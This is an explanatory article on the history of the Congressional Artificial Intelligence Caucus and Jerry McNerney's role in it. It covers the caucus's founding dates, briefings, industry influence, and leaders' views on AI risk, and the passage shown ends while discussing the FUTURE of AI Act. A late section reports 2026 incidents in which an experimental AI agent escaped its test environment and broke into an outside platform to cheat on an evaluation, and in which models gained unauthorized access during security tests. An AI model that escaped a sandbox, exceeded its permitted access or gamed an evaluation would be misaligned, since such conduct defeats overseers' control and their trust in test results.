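# Jerry McNerney and the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus

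## Who founded the Congressional AI Caucus, and what can a caucus do?

The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, or AI Caucus, is a bipartisan group of members of the US House of Representatives that holds briefings on artificial intelligence for lawmakers and their staff. John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, founded it, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, became its first Republican co-chair in the 115th Congress, which began in January 2017. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, later succeeded Delaney.

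Delaney was already running for president while he led the caucus, and he thought the federal government had fallen behind on AI. Japan, China and Canada had national AI strategies and the United States had none, which "struck me as a huge problem", he said in Bloomberg Law's *Tech on the Hill with Rep. John Delaney*. Olson made the caucus bipartisan, and he intended to stay on as co-chair when Delaney left. McNerney had unusual training for a congressman. According to Pillsbury's *The Honorable Jerry McNerney*, a biography from the law firm that later took him on as a policy adviser, he earned a doctorate in differential geometry (the mathematics of curved spaces) in 1981 and worked in industry for more than 20 years, largely on wind power and other renewable energy. He then spent 16 years in Congress.

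### What a caucus may and may not do

The House officially calls a registered caucus a Congressional Member Organization (CMO). *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups*, Sarah Eckman's 2023 report for the Congressional Research Service, defines a CMO as a group of members that registers with the Committee on House Administration to support a common legislative objective.

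To register, a group sends the Committee on House Administration a letter on official letterhead with its name, a statement of purpose, the names of its officers and contact details for the staff responsible for its business. At least one officer must be a member of the House. If the committee approves, it adds the group to a public list for the current Congress. Approval covers only that Congress, so a caucus must register again every two years to keep its status, even if its purpose and leaders have not changed. The committee's *Congressional Member And Staff Organizations* still lists the same steps.

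In return, members may have their office staff help with the caucus's legislative aims. They may write about its subject in official communications and give it a section of their House websites. The caucus may ask for internal House mail, a page on the House intranet and a postbox. However, it has no legal identity and cannot employ anyone. The House gives it no office space or budget, and members may not spend their office allowances to support it as an independent body. It may not run a separate website or send mail at public expense. Neither the caucus nor its members may accept money, goods or services from private people or organizations to support it, although members may pay for things themselves.

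A caucus also has no formal power over legislation. A House bill normally goes to a committee of jurisdiction, the standing committee that can hold hearings on it, amend it and send it to the floor. Caucus members can write a bill together, but they introduce it as individual members, and it goes through the same committee process as any other bill.

A caucus works through persuasion and information. According to Eckman, caucuses hold briefings, draw attention to neglected issues and let members specialize in subjects outside their committee work. They can also coordinate work on issues where committee jurisdiction is unclear or fragmented. This last use suits AI well because the subject spans defense, labor, commerce and science, and no single committee has jurisdiction over all of it.

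Some earlier groups could do much more. The Democratic Study Group, which moderate and liberal House Democrats set up in 1959, had an office and paid staff who wrote research papers and summaries of coming bills. In a 1977 survey that Eckman cites, 37 percent of House members and 66 percent of legislative assistants reported relying heavily on its material for bills due on the floor. In 1995 the House replaced the category of group that could draw on such resources with CMOs, which faced much tighter limits. Since 2015, as a partial exception, members have been able to assign staff to certain large caucuses and pool the money for their salaries. Under the 2023 rules, a caucus needed to have had shared employees from at least 30 members' offices in the previous Congress to qualify, and only 11 caucuses had the status in the 117th Congress (2021–2023). The AI Caucus of 2017, with seven publicly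 named members, was far smaller than that. It set out to educate Congress without the kind of resources the Democratic Study Group had used to produce its research.

The AI Caucus was one of many. Eckman counts 408 CMOs in the 117th Congress, up from 105 two decades earlier, in a House of 435 voting members. She notes that some observers think each caucus means less now that there are so many. The House of 2017 also had a Candy Caucus and a Cement Caucus, so the existence of an AI Caucus is weak evidence that Congress took AI seriously.

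### One caucus, two founding dates

Most accounts date the caucus's founding to 2017. According to Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017), Delaney and Olson founded it in May of that year, and NPR's *Lawmakers* (2017) gives the same month. But in its press release for the launch, *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, the Office of Rep. John Delaney wrote that he had "first founded" the caucus in 2015. The release came out on May 24, 2017, according to the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus' website at the time (*Our Mission*).

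The House's registration lists support the earlier date, even though a politician's office has an obvious interest in claiming it. The Committee on House Administration's *114th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2015), dated June 30, 2015, already lists the AI Caucus, with Delaney as its only officer. Nearly a year later, in the Committee on House Administration's *114th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2016), Delaney was still the only officer, with no Republican counterpart.

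The caucus's registration ended with the 114th Congress. The caucus is absent from the first of two lists for the next term, the Committee on House Administration's *115th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2017) of February 3. The second, which has the same title and is dated September 28, includes the caucus and names Delaney and Olson as its officers, each with one staff contact.

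Both dates are correct, but they refer to different events. Delaney founded the caucus by mid-2015 and led it alone. In 2017 he registered it again, as the rules required, this time with a Republican partner, Olson. Reporters who first learned of the caucus that spring mistook the relaunch for its founding. It seems fair to call Olson a co-founder of the bipartisan caucus, as several of them did, provided Delaney gets credit for founding the original.

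It is less clear how much the original caucus did. Registering a caucus takes only a letter, and Nextgov described a June 2017 event as this one's "inaugural briefing". If that is accurate, the caucus had existed for two years before it briefed anybody, and at first it may have been little more than a name on the list of registered caucuses.

### The launch of 2017

Delaney's office gave the relaunched caucus two goals: to inform policymakers about the technological, economic and social effects of advances in AI, and to help ensure that rapid innovation benefited Americans as fully as possible. The second goal goes beyond education, because it rests on the assumption that rapid innovation is coming and concerns how to share the gains. The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus still uses almost the same wording under its present chairs, Donald Beyer, Michael McCaul, Jay Obernolte and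 Doris Matsui.

Besides the two co-chairs, the release from Delaney's office named five members, all Democrats: Jared Polis of Colorado, Derek Kilmer of Washington, Anna Eshoo of California, André Carson of Indiana and Debbie Dingell of Michigan. The co-chairs came from different parties, but Olson was the only Republican among the seven people named.

Delaney said in the release that the first step was to hear from people at the cutting edge of the technology and from experts who were modelling the changes to come. Nextgov opened its article by remarking that a caucus with no clear legislative agenda was a rarity. In December 2017, Delaney and Olson introduced a bill to create a federal advisory committee on AI. In *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*, a statement from his office at the end of the 115th Congress, Olson credited himself and Delaney with staying true to the caucus's motto,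 "Educate then Legislate".

The education began with a congressional briefing that IBM hosted on June 28, 2017, in which the caucus took part. David Kenny, the senior vice president who ran Watson, IBM's AI business, attended. He also appeared before reporters with Delaney and Dean Garfield, president of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that represented companies including Google, Facebook and Apple. The Hill's *Lawmakers prepare for forthcoming effects of AI on the economy* reports that all three spoke favorably about the future of AI and played down the threat to jobs. Delaney said it was too early to consider many legislative options.

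### Where McNerney was

Delaney's office did not mention McNerney among the members in May 2017, and he does not appear as an officer of the caucus on any of the four registration lists from 2015 to 2017. The lists record only officers, and each caucus keeps its own roll of ordinary members, so he could in principle have joined early without appearing on them. But he could hardly have founded the caucus without being listed as an officer. The committee did list him as co-chair of two other caucuses, the Campaign Finance Reform Caucus in May 2016, with the Republican Walter Jones, and the Grid Innovation Caucus in February 2017, with the Republican Robert Latta.

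McNerney's later biographies do not say that he founded the AI Caucus. Pillsbury's credits him with "chairing" it, but in the same sentence says he "founded and co-chaired" the Grid Innovation Caucus and "founded" the WiFi Caucus. Law firms do not usually understate their advisers' achievements, so the difference in verbs suggests that he did not found the AI Caucus. *Senator McNerney's Biography*, the official page from his present job in the California State Senate, is less helpful because it uses "chaired" for all three groups. GovernmentCIO Media & Research's *AI Caucus Co-Chairs*, published closer to the events, introduced him as the "new co-chair" of a caucus that Olson had formed with Delaney.

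### Whose experts?

The AI Caucus began its work with a briefing by IBM, which invited suspicion about industry influence. In March 2018, the columnist Cheryl Chumley argued in The Washington Times that the caucus's members were well placed to push policies that would enrich themselves. Citing OpenSecrets, a public database of campaign donations, she wrote that in the 2017–2018 election cycle Kilmer had received $19,200 from Microsoft and $10,500 from Boeing, and Dingell $15,200 from Boeing. Polis had received $73,250 since 2007 from the Foundry Group, a venture capital firm with stakes in AI start-ups, and $2,700 from Google's parent company in the latest cycle. She put Delaney's career total from the bank JPMorgan Chase, which was starting to use AI in trading, at $70,600.

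Chumley drew more from the figures than they support. She suggested that lawmakers might be looking for "the next lucrative investment", but she named no AI investment that any member held; the start-up stakes in her column belonged to the Foundry Group. She gave no figures for Olson, Eshoo or Carson. Boeing and JPMorgan Chase have many interests in Washington besides AI, and part of the money from JPMorgan and the Foundry Group came in years before the caucus existed. She pointed to no decision that a donation had bought. The column shows that some members took money from companies with an interest in AI, which is probably true of many House members.

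A more general worry does not depend on donations. Eckman reports that some observers think caucuses can help special interests win undue attention in the legislative process. A member who belongs to a caucus on a subject and also handles it in committee may look like both an advocate and a judge. Eckman was writing about caucuses in general and does not single out the AI Caucus, but the events of June 2017 fit the description. The company that hosted the caucus's first briefing had a product to sell and a position on policies that Congress might consider. Kenny had recently written an open letter to Congress in which, Nextgov reported, he dismissed both a tax on automation and a universal basic income as "cop-outs" and urged lawmakers to reform education instead.

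In the caucus's defense, the House rules forbid it to accept private money, goods or services. Before 1995, House groups could raise outside funds, and one organization complained to the Committee on House Administration that they could take unlimited sums from lobbying groups. Under the current rules, IBM could not have funded the AI Caucus in 2017. Delaney's office had also promised to bring in experts from academia and government as well as from business. Delaney himself went beyond what his guests told him. He said he would be willing to consider legislation if the industry did too little to make its algorithms transparent, and he discussed the tax on automation as a possible source of revenue.

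However, the rule covers only support for the caucus itself, not donations to members' election campaigns, which were Chumley's actual complaint. It also doesn't restrict who may speak to the caucus. Eckman lists inviting outside speakers as an ordinary activity of these groups, so a company can apparently speak to lawmakers and staff without giving the caucus anything the rule forbids. The ban may even make a caucus rely more on such speakers. With no budget or researchers of its own, it has to learn from people who will explain the subject for free, and companies and trade associations can afford to do so. Garfield offered his association's help in educating Congress on the day he appeared with Delaney.

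The promise to hear academics is the better answer, but it can only be judged by who is invited. The only event Delaney's office announced at the launch was IBM's, and the outside experts reporters named that day came from IBM and the technology industry's trade association.

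## What did McNerney do as co-chair?

Olson announced at an Intel-sponsored Axios event on AI policy on December 13, 2018, that McNerney would replace Delaney as his co-chair. Delaney was leaving to concentrate on his presidential campaign. Axios' *The Reality of the Artificial* (2018), published the next day, covers remarks by Olson, Delaney and Dingell but none by McNerney. Olson's office thanked Delaney in a statement the same day but did not name his replacement.

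McNerney took over as co-chair with the new Congress in January 2019 and served about four years, until he left the House in January 2023. Roll Call's 2023 article *Europe's approach to regulate AI seen as too hasty for US* says he chaired the caucus for five years. Five years is too long even counting from Olson's announcement, and McNerney shared the post with a Republican.

McNerney first co-chaired the caucus with Olson, throughout the 116th Congress. The Committee on House Administration's *Congressional Member Organizations*, an undated list from that Congress, names both as the caucus's officers, with one staff contact each. Olson's contact also handled the Corrosion Prevention Caucus, so AI can only have been part of that person's job. The arrangement was the same under Delaney in 2017.

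### The briefings and their audience

Because it had so little staff, the caucus relied on other organizations to supply experts and often a venue. It had done so before McNerney arrived. In 2018 it used its Twitter feed largely to publicize events that others ran, including Politico panels on AI and work and a discussion of AI in health care where Olson gave the opening remarks.

On Friday, June 21, 2019, the caucus was due to host a panel in the Rayburn House Office Building with CompTIA, a trade association for the information technology industry. According to CompTIA's announcement (2019), McNerney and his co-chair, Olson, would open the event and then hand over to three speakers. They were a director of business development in Intel's AI products group; a senior vice president at Dell EMC, which sold data storage and servers; and Parsa Mirhaji, a physician who taught computational biology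 at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine. CompTIA invited people to register online, so the event was open to more than just lawmakers.

Delaney's office had promised to bring in academics as well as companies, and Mirhaji's place on the panel partly kept that promise. But the panel's subject favored AI. Although the headline of CompTIA's announcement mentioned both "benefits and challenges", the text said the speakers would highlight the economic and social benefits of adopting AI widely. Nobody on the panel came from a labor union or a civil liberties group, even though the fear of losing jobs was one reason people attended the caucus's meetings.

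McNerney also spoke at industry events. At a 2019 conference held by NVIDIA, whose chips most AI developers use to train their systems, he discussed Congress's approach to AI with Ned Finkle, the company's vice president for government affairs. Their session, *How the U.S. Congress Views AI* (Finkle and McNerney, 2019), was billed to companies and researchers as a first-hand look at what lawmakers were thinking.

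Speaking alongside Olson at a 2019 forum on AI in government held by GovernmentCIO Media & Research, McNerney said that caucus meetings are usually lightly attended, but that the AI Caucus's meetings averaged around 15 members of Congress. He said staff often filled the room "shoulder to shoulder", even on days when members and their aides usually leave Washington for their districts.

These figures come only from a co-chair, who had a reason to make his caucus sound popular. If they are right, 15 members is an impressive turnout for a voluntary briefing, but only about 3 percent of the House. The full rooms of staff may have mattered more, since aides prepare members for hearings and help draft their bills.

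Even congressional aides who love AI probably lack deep knowledge of it, Austin Carson said in *Building AI Across America* (2022), a talk on how to engage with Congress. They may have prepared for a couple of hearings and sat through some meetings while keeping up with a dozen other subjects. Carson, a former House aide who later worked with the caucus, admitted that he had been embarrassed in front of experts when he was "the AI guy" himself, and had tried to "seem smart for a second". A briefing open to any aide was a sensible response, though an hour with a panel could hardly make anyone an expert.

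### How many members did the caucus have?

McNerney and Olson spoke at an AI summit held by Politico on September 17, 2019. By then the caucus had 24 members, compared with the seven people named at its launch in 2017, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. That was less than 6 percent of the House. MeriTalk did not break the number down by party, and the House's lists name only officers.

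If most of the 15 or so members of Congress at a typical meeting belonged to the caucus, more than half of its members attended. But many of them may not have belonged, which would be better evidence that the caucus was educating Congress and not just a group of enthusiasts.

At the Politico summit, McNerney described his job much as Olson had since 2017. "My main goal is to educate Congress," he said, adding that AI is scary to people who don't know much about it. The co-chairs also did a good deal of advocacy. McNerney said they wanted America to lead in AI, and Olson said "our job right now is to get more money" for its development, because he thought China might be outspending the United States four to one. At the GovernmentCIO Media & Research forum, they also called for federal agencies to share data and work together on AI instead of duplicating one another's projects.

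Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who spoke separately at the summit, thought Congress needed stronger institutions than a caucus. He said seven House committees shared responsibility for technology, so "no committee is in charge of AI". He proposed a free-standing technology committee. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had given members objective analysis of scientific and technical questions until 1995. The office would have had its own experts, which McNerney's caucus lacked.

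### What the caucus left on record

Olson told the summit that the caucus had "held lots of meetings". By late 2020 it had held at least four with industry, on topics such as bias and the use of personal data. It had also worked with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards and measurements, on a common vocabulary for AI. A common vocabulary is useful because a law that applies to AI has to define it, and members who mean different things by words such as "bias" can support the same bill while disagreeing about what it requires.

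The caucus published very little about its work. In November 2020, nearly two years into McNerney's tenure, the newest item on its media page was still Olson's farewell to Delaney. The item below it dated from spring 2018, when Delaney and Olson pressed Facebook to explain how it planned to use AI and what it was doing about bias and privacy. The caucus may still have been active, since a caucus can brief people without issuing press releases, but the evidence for its activity in these years comes mostly from the co-chairs' own remarks and from the organizations that held events with them.

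### A weaker caucus after 2020

In 2019, Olson promised that the caucus would survive the 2020 elections. It did, but he left Congress in January 2021, and Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, succeeded him as co-chair.

The AI Caucus had to register again for the 117th Congress, but it is missing from the Committee on House Administration's *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2021), a list revised in July, six months into the term. The caucus may simply have registered late, as in 2017, though more than 200 other groups had registered by July.

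McNerney told Roll Call in 2023 that attendance had also dropped "pretty significantly" after the COVID-19 pandemic and the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. He gave no numbers, so the decline cannot be compared with the caucus's 15 members in 2019. Both of his explanations are plausible. The pandemic made it harder to fill a room with staff, and the attack soured relations between the parties, whose cooperation the caucus depended on. McNerney later cited "grotesque and ugly" partisanship as his reason for leaving Congress. His admission that attendance fell is more credible than his earlier boast about packed rooms, because it didn't make him look good.

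In 2021, Dragoș Tudorache contacted McNerney. Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament and a former judge, later steered the European Union's AI Act to a vote in the Parliament. According to Roll Call, he wanted to know what American policymakers thought about AI's effects on workers, industry and society. Recalling the conversation two years later, McNerney said that US lawmakers and their staff had shown a "tremendous amount of interest in learning about AI". Given his remarks about attendance in the same interview, that description fits 2019 better than 2021.

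Tudorache's contact with McNerney shows that the caucus was noticed abroad. A European who wanted to discuss AI with Congress had no obvious committee chair to call, for the reason Foster had given, but McNerney's title at least showed that he was interested in the subject. Roll Call does not describe any joint work afterward. Both men arranged for experts to brief their colleagues, but Tudorache's colleagues were considering a draft law.

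### AI Across America

In McNerney's last term, the caucus introduced its most ambitious project, AI Across America, which aimed to make AI education, training and research available to communities throughout the country. In the same announcement, he and Gonzalez said that Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat and caucus member since 2017, and Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, would join them as vice chairs, giving each party two of the four leaders.

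The announcement was probably made between autumn 2021 and spring 2022. It named the caucus's partner as SeedAI, a nonprofit that Carson founded about a year before his October 2022 talk, and it came before the project's first event on June 2, 2022.

The caucus and SeedAI planned to hold a series of forums with experts from different disciplines, regions and social backgrounds. After an exploratory period, the four leaders would announce "lines of effort and potential outputs for this Congress". Carson supported the plan with a survey that SeedAI had commissioned from the polling company Morning Consult. He said Americans of all political views wanted the federal government to invest in diversifying the AI workforce and in bringing training and research to their communities. The finding is weak support for the plan, because few people object to investment in their own communities and SeedAI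 existed to promote this policy.

Carson knew both the caucus's leaders and the industry. The Wilson Center's biography *Austin Carson* says that he had been McCaul's legislative director and later set up NVIDIA's government affairs operation in Washington. He told his audience in 2022 that he had received many requests from congressional offices while at NVIDIA, and had wanted to answer them in a way that did not simply serve one company. He also advised people interested in AI policy to "invest in the coordination entity", meaning groups such as the AI Caucus. They should help such groups in ways that also addressed their own concerns, and do more than offer themselves as a "resource", a term he said he had heard about 50 times a week.

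The co-chairs were never this frank about why outsiders do so much of the caucus's work. Although SeedAI's aim was public-spirited, it had a policy agenda of its own.

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI co-hosted the first forum, which took place in the San Francisco Bay Area. TheBridge's events page, *Community connecting tech, policy and politics*, advertised a conversation with Eshoo and people from 16 organizations. Fourteen were companies, including Google, Meta, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services and Palantir. The other two were Black in AI, which supports Black researchers, and the California College of the Arts. The discussions were off the record, and their five topics included equity, what communities need to build AI, the people and tools needed to test it, and its use in the public sector.

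The project began in Silicon Valley, an odd choice given that it was meant for communities without AI companies and researchers, and the guest list reflected the location. Later forums took place farther away. Carson's *Written Comments* to a 2023 Senate forum lists meetings in Palo Alto, Chicago, Houston and Washington during the project's first year. SeedAI also worked with the caucus and a federal task force to study a shared national infrastructure for AI research, which would give researchers outside the largest companies access to computing power and data.

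The forums that the caucus had promised took place in at least four cities. The "outputs for this Congress" are harder to find. Carson named none that the caucus's leaders had announced. The successor he described was SeedAI's own series of local events, called Hack the Future, which was to visit Tulsa and Cleveland as well as Houston and Chicago.

McNerney and Gonzalez both left Congress in January 2023, and the vice chairs were in place to succeed them. Carson had called McCaul the "soon-to-be chair" in October 2022. By early 2024, Eshoo was a co-chair and Donald Beyer of Virginia had become a vice chair, according to *US House of Representatives launches AI Task Force*, a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper.

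## What did the caucus's leaders say about the risks of AI?

In July 2017, two months after the AI Caucus relaunched, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". Bill Gates and the physicist Stephen Hawking had also raised concerns. That October, NPR interviewed Delaney and Olson and asked about Musk's warnings. GBH (2017), a public broadcaster in Boston, published highlights of the interview. Their answers were hopeful, and the caucus's leaders stayed hopeful for the next five years.

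### Delaney and Olson answer Musk

Olson thought Musk was playing on people's fear of change. He said of AI taking over the world, "That won't happen", because AI systems are machines that become "sort of intelligent" by learning from what they have done. This is a fair description of machine learning, but it doesn't support his conclusion, because a machine that learns may learn much more. Olson also complained that his generation hears "AI" and thinks of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film in which a spaceship's computer turns on its crew. He said that was "not the AI we know right now", which was true in 2017, but Musk was warning about future AI.

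Delaney had a better argument than Olson. He accepted that someone might one day build AI-powered drones that could kill 10,000 people in 30 seconds. But he expected "a thousand opportunities for human intervention" before then, through programming, transparency and rules that government and industry would write together. His optimism depended on people using those opportunities, so Congress had work to do beyond calming people down, which was the only role Olson's optimism left for it.

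Delaney said AI would certainly disrupt many jobs, but that innovation had always created more jobs than it had taken away. Even if that pattern holds, displaced workers may not be the people who get the new jobs.

Olson listed safety first among the issues AI raised, ahead of cybersecurity, ethics and data security. He seems to have meant safety in the ordinary sense. He said self-driving cars would kill far fewer people than human drivers do, and a lawsuit would settle the occasional mistake. A lawsuit can compensate the victim of a crash, but it doesn't address Delaney's concern about drones.

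Delaney also wanted federal departments to give Congress their best guesses about AI's effects over the next five, 10 and 25 years. The Treasury would report on financial markets, the Defense Department on weapons, and the Labor Department on employment. He didn't propose a report on loss of control, the danger that people could no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Olson was still arguing with the pessimists two years later. At GovernmentCIO Media & Research's 2019 forum, he said that smart people bring up AI and "say Armageddon". He replied that the machines "will never become humans" and that "we control what they'll do". But a machine needn't be human to do damage, and Musk and others doubted that people would stay in control. Olson did concede that AI could be biased, but he blamed this on people and said programmers had to keep their own natural biases out of their programs.

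### McNerney on jobs and bias

McNerney, who shared the stage with Olson that day, didn't talk about Armageddon. He said AI would replace some parts of people's jobs, but the parts it couldn't replace would stay important and might lead to new opportunities. He thought AI could transform health care, cities, transportation and the electrical grid.

He was more specific at a Politico event on July 24, 2019, which MeriTalk covered. He said AI could do "tremendous public good" by helping doctors make better diagnoses, making farming more precise and tracking the flow of energy so that people didn't use too much. He suggested that the farming and energy uses could also help with climate change. "But there are risks", he added, and he named one, job displacement. Delaney had expected new jobs to replace the lost ones, as they had in the past. McNerney said AI could create more jobs than it displaced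 "if we do it correctly", and he called for government leadership on workforce development.

By June 2020 he had added bias to his list of risks. In INFORMS's *Special Edition of Resoundingly Human Featuring Congressman Jerry McNerney* (2020), a podcast from a professional association for operations research and analytics, he said the country must "put guardrails in place" against harms such as job displacement and bias. He wanted to use AI to raise productivity and create jobs, with guardrails to limit the damage. AI can cause both harms while working under human direction, so neither concern is about people losing control of it.

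### "Some big mind"

McNerney came closest to addressing that question in September 2022, a few months before he left the House. An interviewer for Roll Call's *Congress is about to lose its science guy* asked him to name one thing his colleagues got wrong about AI. "They basically don't understand what it means", he said. "Is this some big mind that's going to take over the world? No." He said AI would make people more productive, though it might displace some workers. He then mentioned its benefits for farming, health care and the climate, and said there were "also some risks", without naming any others.

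A reader would naturally conclude from this answer that McNerney thought the fear of a takeover was baseless, because he spoke of the future ("going to") and offered the takeover as an example of what his colleagues misunderstood. He may have meant only that the AI of 2022 was not a big mind, which was true. The interview is condensed, and he may have said more than Roll Call printed.

He had encountered the opposing argument before he dismissed it. Asked for the last book he had read, he named two, including William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which is about our duties to future generations and treats an AI takeover as a serious possibility. He may have found the argument unconvincing, or he may not have wanted to use a short answer to discuss it in a newspaper that Congress reads.

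### What McNerney said after Congress

McNerney left the House in January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the subjects of his talks soon changed. Pillsbury (2024) lists a talk he gave that March at Florida Atlantic University, "Should Chatbots be Regulated, Can They Be, and How?", and another in June at the National Intelligence University, "Some Methods to Controlling the Advance of AI", which was part of a program on AI safety. Both titles concern regulating or controlling AI, but neither specifies which dangers he had in mind. The same biography credits him with bringing people together, as chair of the caucus, to discuss "regulatory and safety issues". That description emphasizes safety more than he did in his interviews and speeches at the time.

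As a state senator preparing for a new session, McNerney still called the effect on people's jobs "one of my biggest concerns". In the same interview, excerpted on his official site as *Lawmakers gear up for more debate on AI in the new session*, he also said he wanted to make sure that AI "doesn't act on its own in a way that would be destructive". This differs from concerns about bias or unemployment because the harm would come from something the AI did without anyone telling it to.

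McNerney's office was slow to include loss of control in its official warnings. In August 2026, Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* listed psychological harm to children, bias, cybersecurity and fraud, election tampering, misinformation, deepfakes and widespread job displacement, but not loss of control.

A month later, McNerney went much further in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. He said news from that week had shown that pairing the strongest models with agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) created "real threats to humanity". The law, SB 813, creates a voluntary framework for independent organizations to assess the safety of AI systems. McNerney, who had spent four years trying to educate Congress about AI, said California had to take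 the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so".

That same month, the Manteca Bulletin's *McNerney speaking at United Nations on AI safety risks* announced that he would address world leaders and AI experts in New York on September 24. No account of his remarks seems to have been published, so the speech shows his interest in safety but not his position. The day before he was due to speak, executives from three leading AI companies briefed the Security Council amid warnings that AI could soon improve itself and slip beyond human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

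A group called AI Safety Connect also held an invitation-only meeting at UN headquarters, and McNerney may have spoken there. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), a report originally from The Manila Times, describes a talk at the meeting by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern deep learning. Bengio said serious risks arise when an AI system has a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it to act. These conditions don't require a humanlike mind, so by Bengio's account McNerney could have been right in 2022 that AI was no "big mind" but wrong to reassure people.

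McNerney's view on jobs hardly changed between 2019 and 2026, but his view of the largest danger probably did. His wish that AI should not act destructively on its own is hard to reconcile with his flat "No" in 2022. His later warning of threats to humanity is weaker evidence of a change, since people might use AI agents to cause a catastrophe without the AI takeover he had laughed off. In September 2026 he gave new evidence as his reason, but he didn't say what it was or mention his earlier answer. He had expressed the worry about AI acting on its own well before that week, so the news can at most have strengthened it. He also had a law to promote in 2026, just as in 2022 he had a caucus whose purpose was to make AI less frightening.

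### A caucus for AI safety

On November 19, 2026, three House members launched a second caucus on AI, the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They were George Whitesides, a California Democrat; Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican; and Donald Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who also co-chairs the AI Caucus. Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) calls it the first congressional caucus to focus specifically on the safety and security risks of increasingly advanced AI. The dangers it names are catastrophic misuse, loss of control and threats to national security.

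The founders could point to recent incidents. In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform, to cheat on an evaluation, though no human had told it to. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its own models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. Olson had said in 2019 that "we control what they'll do", but these incidents showed that this was no longer always true.

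The claim to be first looks fair, because the mission statement of the older group, the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, doesn't name any dangers. The caucus refers there to AI's "impacts" and to the "implications and opportunities" of new technology. "Impacts" and "implications" could include dangers.

The two caucuses also have different aims. Both arrange for experts to brief members and staff, but the new one also intends to write and endorse bills, campaign in public for AI safety, and call in developers and officials soon after a serious incident. The AI Caucus's old motto was "Educate then Legislate". The new caucus plans to do both at once, though neither caucus is allowed a budget or formal power over bills. The new caucus's founders share some of the older one's optimism. They put "innovation" in the name, and Whitesides rejected the choice between doing nothing and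 banning AI.

Three of the AI Caucus's four chairs joined the new caucus, Beyer as a co-chair and Jay Obernolte and Doris Matsui as founding members. The fourth, Michael McCaul, was not on the list. Bill Foster, who had complained in 2019 that no committee was in charge of AI, also joined, as did April McClain Delaney, who now holds the seat once held by her husband, the AI Caucus's founder. The shared leaders make the new caucus look more like an addition to the AI Caucus than a challenge to it, though the chairs who joined evidently thought the AI Caucus wasn't enough.

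The new caucus began with 29 members, including the co-chairs, whereas the AI Caucus had only 24 members more than two years after its relaunch. Seven of the new caucus's 26 founding members other than the co-chairs were Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, found that number notable because the White House has steadily opposed regulating AI.

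### Was the early emphasis right?

There is a good case that the AI Caucus's leaders stressed the right things between 2017 and 2022. Most AI systems of those years sorted images, recommended products or predicted text, and a person or an ordinary program decided what to do with the result. In Bengio's terms, they lacked both the capability to pursue a harmful goal of their own and the opportunity to act on it. But bias was already a problem, and workers had reason to worry about automation. Many members of Congress also knew almost nothing about AI. For a lawmaker whose idea of it came from a film, an hour on how the technology worked was probably more useful than an hour on how it might end the world.

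However, warnings were available, some of them from inside the House. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat who later became a founding member of the new caucus, spoke about AI's promise and peril at a UCLA commencement in 2005, according to his *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026). Congress is slow, so it needs to hear about a danger years before it arrives. The agent broke into Hugging Face less than nine years after Delaney's interview with NPR, well within the 10 years he had wanted government forecasts to cover. Two months after the break-in, Beyer was still pressing House leaders to act, as the title of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) shows.

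The second case is stronger against what the leaders denied than against what they emphasized. They had good reason to spend most of their time on jobs and bias, but much less reason to tell people that the larger fear was a mistake. They could have said that nobody had lost control of an AI system yet and that Congress should find out whether that could happen. Delaney came close to saying this in 2017, and McNerney, who had far more scientific training than most of his colleagues, was well placed to say it in 2022.

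## Did the caucus change what Congress did about AI?

Congress enacted two AI laws, on December 27, 2020, and January 1, 2021, and McNerney, a leader of the caucus, had sponsored or cosponsored both. It is hard to tell whether the caucus itself won support for those laws or made Congress pay more attention to AI. A caucus has no formal power over bills, so researchers have to infer its influence from who proposed each bill and who advanced it.

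### The FUTURE of AI Act

The first AI bill from the caucus's leaders, the FUTURE of AI Act (H.R. 4625), failed. Delaney and Olson introduced it on December 12, 2017. Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Ed Markey joined them in proposing it, according to *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill* (Office of Sen. Maria Cantwell, 2017). The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus posted the announcement on its website, so it evidently saw the bill as part of its work.

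The *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* would have required the Secretary of Commerce to set up an AI advisory committee with 19 voting members: six from industry, six from civil society, five from universities and research, and two from labor organizations. At least two of the civil society members had to come from civil liberties or civil rights advocacy groups. This membership was better balanced than the caucus's 2019 panel with CompTIA. The committee could also have raised up to half of its spending from private donors, which the House forbids a caucus to do.

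The committee would have had 540 days to report on subjects such as jobs, bias, privacy and investment. The bill also called for advice on artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a future system at least as advanced as a person across cognitive, emotional and social behavior. It did not list loss of control as a topic, although the committee could have added topics.

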